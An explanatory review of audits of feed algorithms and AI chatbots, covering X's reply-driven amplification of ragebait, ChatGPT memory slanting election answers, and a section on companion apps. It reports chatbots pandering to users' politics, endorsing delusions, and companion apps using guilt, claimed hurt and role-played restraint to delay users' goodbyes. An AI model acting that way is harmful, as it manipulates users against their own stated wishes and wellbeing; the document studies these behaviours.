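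None of these methods can easily show that a system changed anyone's beliefs. Suppose an audit finds that people with hostile feeds dislike the other party more than people with calm feeds do. The feeds may have made people hostile, or the algorithm may show hostile posts to people who were already hostile because they respond to them. Randomly assigning feeds would separate the two explanations, but most audits only observe the feeds people already have. Audits are useful mainly because they give a realistic picture of what people see, which laboratory studies have to assume.

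### What Twitter's ranking amplified

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of posts for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. One set was the first ten posts the site's algorithm would have shown the user, and the other was the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the posts in random order.

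| Share of political posts that | Algorithm | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| expressed anger | 62% | 52% |
| were hostile to the author's political opponents | 46% | 38% |
| came from the user's own side | 50% | 48% |
| came from the other side | 16% | 11% |

The algorithm showed people more posts from opponents than the chronological feed did, so it didn't limit them to people who agreed with them. But the posts it selected made users feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08. Each user rated posts from both feeds, so differences between users can't explain these results. However, users were reporting their reactions to single posts right after reading them. The Meta experiment that moved people to a chronological feed for months found no change in polarization.

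Users didn't particularly want the political posts the algorithm chose. They rated its selection as a whole slightly higher than the chronological one (0.06 SD), but rated its political posts lower (0.18 SD).

An obvious remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want to see. When Milli and colleagues simulated this with the same posts, anger and hostility fell, but almost entirely because posts from the other side dropped out. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Users would find such a feed more pleasant but learn less from it about people they disagree with. However, the simulation chose from only about 20 posts per user, whereas a platform could search millions for civil posts by opponents.

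### How angry replies shape a feed

A later audit of the same site, by then called X, suggests why its algorithm promoted posts that users disliked. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users, recruited in September and October 2024 with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tolerance and dominance, and installed a browser extension that collected their algorithmic feed and their feed of followed accounts.

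Posts from the accounts people followed reflected the values they had stated. The algorithm tended to do the opposite, and was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the researchers trace this to replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions but had an outsized influence on the algorithm. They describe a loop:

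1. The algorithm shows a user a post that offends her.
2. She replies to object.
3. The algorithm counts the reply as engagement, just as it would if she had liked the post enough to discuss it.
4. It raises its estimate of how likely she is to reply to similar posts, and moves them up her feed.
5. She sees more of them and has more to object to.

Rare replies can outweigh common likes in a feed's ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed scores each post by adding the chance that a user will like it to ten times the chance that she will reply. A post she agrees with has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. An offensive post has a 1% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.01 + 0.30 = 0.31 and ranks first. If she replies a few times and the estimated chance of a reply rises to 5%, similar posts score 0.51. If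 replies had counted the same as likes, the original two posts would have scored 0.105 and 0.04, and the one she agrees with would have ranked first.

The study was observational, so people who reply a lot might have unusual feeds for other reasons. But X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely confirmed the mechanism when 404 Media reported the findings in August 2026. He said X had known that angry replies caused people to see more such content. A month earlier, X had multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for posts by friends, which he said had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. In the example, an agreeable post by a friend would then score 0.10 + 0.75 = 0.85 and rank above the offensive one.

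The loop was stronger for Democrats. Ziv Epstein, the lead author, told 404 Media that X might simply have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might be more willing to reply to posts they disagree with. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues partly supports the first explanation, since X's algorithm was already favouring conservative posts in 2023.

Some of the same researchers had argued in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) that engagement ranking is never neutral between values, and proposed letting users' own values guide their feeds. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* describes a browser extension that does this. The team accepts that the extension could produce feeds that only echo their users, as happened in the simulation by Milli and colleagues.

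Neither audit measured what users came to believe about the other side. A user caught in the loop would unintentionally help select which opponents she sees, and that sample would over-represent those who make her angriest. The laboratory work on selection neglect suggests she wouldn't fully correct for this.

### ChatGPT's memory and the 2026 midterms

Chatbots are harder to audit than feeds because each answer is written for one person. ChatGPT's memory feature also lets it draw on earlier conversations, so a researcher with a blank account may get different answers than an ordinary user would. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University, describes an audit that dealt with this by using people's own accounts.

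Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the last days before the midterm elections, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races. Participants first described their politics in a survey that the researchers didn't share with ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent each question from the participant's account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered four subjects:

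- where the Senate candidates stood on an issue, such as corporate corruption
- the current administration, for example how tariffs had affected the country
- whom to vote for, given the issue the question named as most important
- local election news, such as what had happened at a Trump rally.

Two AI judges, one made by Anthropic and one by OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received the four answers to each question together, in random order, and weren't told which ones had used memory.

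ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so answers with and without memory would differ somewhat even if memory had no effect. The researchers repeated the questions, which let them measure this variation and subtract it. Suppose the two answers with memory score −1 and −1.5, and the two without it score 0 and −0.5. The four possible gaps between an answer with memory and one without average 1 point, while the two answers in each setting differ by 0.5 points. Memory therefore accounts for the remaining 0.5 points.

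By this measure, memory changed the slant of answers by 0.12 SD on average, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The change was largest for questions about news. Answers also moved 0.10 SD towards the participant's own party, to the left for Democrats and to the right for Republicans.

The judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of 576 ChatGPT answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The researchers also did not find substantial differences in the sources it cited or in its tone. The slant seems to have come mostly from which facts an answer included and emphasized, which makes it closer to curation than to argument.

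Some answers also changed much more than the average. A Democrat in Michigan asked whom to vote for if they cared most about protecting democracy. An answer without memory scored 0, while one with memory scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. When a Republican in Ohio asked about drug costs, the answer leaned Democratic without memory (−1.5) and was neutral with it (0).

These results are preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change. The sample was small and limited to people who had agreed to install an extension. The researchers chose the questions, and participants could hide parts of the answers before sharing them. The AI judges are another weakness. A personalised answer may have mentioned a detail that revealed the user's politics, and a judge may have mistaken this for slant. This is a more serious concern than a constant lean in the judges, which would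 cancel out when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

The comparison may also miss some personalisation, because even with memory off, ChatGPT can often still access a user's name, rough location and pattern of use.

The 0.10 SD is a change in answers, not in readers' beliefs. The experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which deliberately one-sided summaries shifted attitudes by about 0.26 SD, gives a rough idea of the effect on a reader. If the judges would have scored those summaries 3 in either direction, and if effects shrink in proportion to slant, a slant of 0.08 points would shift a reader by about 0.007 SD per answer. That is tiny, though a regular user would get many answers that lean the same way.

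### Other audits of chatbots

Research with simulated users has found much stronger personalisation than the Princeton audit did. *AI Pandering* used language models to play people with different political outlooks, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok without stating their ideology. The chatbots inferred each user's outlook and adjusted how much they agreed and how much confidence they expressed in factual claims. They recommended different news sources to left-wing and right-wing users, and moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations.

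The most likely reason for the gap is that a simulated partisan reveals her politics in every message, while a real user's memory may consist mostly of recipes and work emails. The simulated conversations also lasted several turns, which gave the chatbots more chances to yield to the user's views. The two audits probably mark the ends of a range, with a partisan who argues about politics every day near the upper end.

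Users have limited control over what a chatbot remembers about them. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) examines two routes to lasting personalisation in ChatGPT, one of which is standing instructions written by the user. ChatGPT's memory feature, however, saves most entries without being asked. Columbia Journalism Review describes a study of 2,050 memory entries from 80 people, in which the system had created 96% without an explicit request.

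A user can also get partisan advice by asking for it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed a liberal Democrat who asked Claude about the Los Angeles mayoral primary and how she could help stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than another candidate, Nithya Raman. The user had supplied the goal and wanted tactics, so this differs from an unrequested slant. The case also shows that the low rate of endorsements in the Princeton audit depends on how people phrase their questions.

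Some slants are the same for every user. Digital Trends reports a *Washington Post* test in which OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers to 80% of a set of political questions, while Google's Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time. The test used short answers, which leave little room for balance, so the results might differ in longer conversations. If the slant is real, it could shift average opinion more than memory does, because it pushes all users in the same direction.

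Chatbots also leave out information. *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*, from the States United Democracy Center, reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave incomplete answers to common questions about voting and connected people with authoritative election information less than half the time. Such an omission could keep someone from voting without changing her opinion of any candidate.

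### Companions that delay a goodbye

Companion apps make money from the time people spend on them, so their makers have a reason to keep users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested whether six popular apps try to do so when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o acted as the user, exchanging four messages with each companion before saying it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand.

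| App | Farewells that drew an emotionally manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Excluding Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, the average is 37.4%. (The abstract gives 43%, which doesn't match the counts for the individual apps.) The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included hinting at something they would miss, claiming to be hurt, and role-playing physical restraint.

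Users explicitly said goodbye in 11.5% of 20,810 real conversations on Flourish. If the rate were the same on the other apps, about 4% of conversations would include one of these tactics. The heaviest users would be most affected, because farewells became much more common in long conversations.

De Freitas and colleagues also tested the tactics in an experiment. After 15 minutes with a chatbot, 1,161 adults sent a farewell and got one of six replies. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for another 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages on average, compared with 16 seconds and 0.2 messages after a plain goodbye. Every other tactic also prolonged the conversation. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, accounted for the extra engagement. Among people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

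An extra minute of chat is a modest gain, and delaying someone's goodbye is not the same as changing their beliefs. But a companion app that can delay people who are trying to leave has more time to influence them in other ways. The tactic could also drive users away, since manipulative farewells made people more inclined to give up the app in another of the experiments.

### How many people are exposed

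Published estimates of the share of Americans who use AI for election information range from 8% to 40%. The lowest comes from the Pew Research Center report *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). The highest comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, and appears in the Algorithms+Elections Project's account of its audit. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) and *Views on AI in elections* (Verasight, 2026) give two more figures, for politics in general.

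| What people reported | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% | Adults, October 2026 |
| Planning to seek political information from chatbots | 15% | Registered voters, May 2026 |
| Having used AI for election-related information | 40% | Adults |
| Using chatbots at least occasionally to inform themselves about politics | About 44% | Adults, April 2026 |

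The figures rise as the questions get broader. Pew asked about one election and one kind of tool, while broader questions about "AI" and "politics" could include reading a search engine's summary or asking how a bill becomes law. The surveys also differ in whether they asked about plans or actions, and whether they covered registered voters or all adults.

The wording of Pew's survey questions affects how many people report getting news from chatbots. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked adults in February 2026 whether they ever used chatbots to get news, and 13% said yes. Another Pew survey asked how often people did so, and Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 35% answered at least "rarely" in August 2026. Growth can't explain the gap, because the question about frequency had already produced 25% in 2025. Many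 people who would tick "rarely" presumably say no to a yes-or-no question.

The narrower figures are probably more useful for judging influence on beliefs, since someone who asked a chatbot about politics once last year has had little exposure. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the survey, says that 76% of these users looked up candidates' positions and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose. The second group is about 3% of all U.S. adults.

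AI summaries in search results reach far more people than chatbots do. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of adults in August 2026 said they came across the summaries at least sometimes, up from 65% a year earlier. When Pew Research Center asked in February whether people ever read them, 60% said yes. Both figures depend on people noticing the summaries, and many voters who get an AI answer will think they have just used Google, according to the newsletter Anchor Change. However, most searches have nothing to do with politics, so these figures don't show that summaries reach ten times as many voters as chatbots do on political subjects.

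Using chatbots for companionship is much rarer. About 4% of adults told Pew Research Center that they did so, and 10% used them for emotional support or advice. In the United States, 4% of adults is still around ten million people. Some of them may spend hours a day with a companion, but a survey of how many people ever use one doesn't measure that.

### Reports of delusion

In the most alarming accounts, people became convinced of plainly false things after long conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them. The sycophancy experiments make such accounts plausible, since even short conversations with an agreeable chatbot left people more certain of their views. Quartz (2026) describes how memory could make this worse. The system stores a user's phrasing and preferences, so one agreeable answer can shape later ones, even weeks later and on another subject.

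In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025, some about suicides and others about delusions. Their plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released its model GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. OpenAI responded that it trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of distress and guide people towards real-world support.

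A legal complaint is an allegation, and lawyers choose the cases and quotations that help their clients. But a full transcript can prove that a publicly released chatbot endorsed a delusion, and show how many weeks this went on and whether the user or the chatbot mentioned the idea first. An experiment can't establish these things, because no ethics board would let researchers try to produce such a case. One well-documented example is enough to refute a claim that a system never behaves this way.

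Case reports can't show how often chatbot users develop psychosis, and they seldom show that the chatbot was the cause. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 adults have a first episode of psychosis each year, whether or not they use chatbots. A group of 100 million adult users would then include 20,000 such people a year, and many would talk to the chatbot about what was on their minds. Their transcripts could look alarming even if the chatbot had made no difference. The chatbot might also have made an episode longer or more severe without starting it. It might have talked other people out of false beliefs, but those cases wouldn't have led to lawsuits.

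Researchers could compare people who developed delusions with similar people who didn't, and check whether the first group had used chatbots more heavily beforehand. Early symptoms could themselves lead someone to spend all night talking to a chatbot, so researchers would need to know exactly when people used the chatbots, which the companies' logs record to the second.

Even if chatbots caused only a small share of cases, the harm could be severe for those affected and still barely change an average taken over all users.

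### What outside researchers can see

Outsiders can see only the feeds that users agree to share. A browser extension doesn't record what those users see on their phones, which posts the algorithm considered but didn't show, or the predictions it used to rank posts. Epstein and colleagues could therefore observe that X amplified certain posts, but had to infer why. Bier's claim that a change reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude is based on figures that only X has.

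Researchers studying chatbots have to give up scale to gain realism. The cheapest method is to send questions automatically through a company's programming interface (API). MIT researchers gathered 16 million answers on the 2024 election, and one of them told Fortune (2025) that such studies should accompany every American election. But the Algorithms+Elections Project points out that the product people use adds instructions, tools and memory that the API lacks. To include memory, the Princeton researchers had to recruit users one by one, and ended up with 160.

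Private conversations are even harder to obtain. De Freitas and colleagues audited six companion apps but also had records of real users' conversations for only one, Flourish, which was the only app that never used manipulative farewells. For the other five they relied on scripted users, who can't show how a companion treats someone it has talked to for a year. Ethics rules also prevented them from publishing transcripts of their own experiments, so other researchers can't recheck the coding.

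In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society, including to elections. Companies can ask to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Access to data doesn't include permission to experiment. A researcher with complete records of what people saw would still have to separate the effect of the feed from that of the users' own habits, which shaped it, and would need to survey the same people about their beliefs.

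Audits also go out of date quickly. A study published in August 2026 used feeds from autumn 2024, and X had changed the rule it criticised a month before publication. The Princeton researchers released their results within a week of the election, but had to call them preliminary. A company can compare two versions of its system on millions of users in an afternoon, and doesn't have to tell anyone the results.
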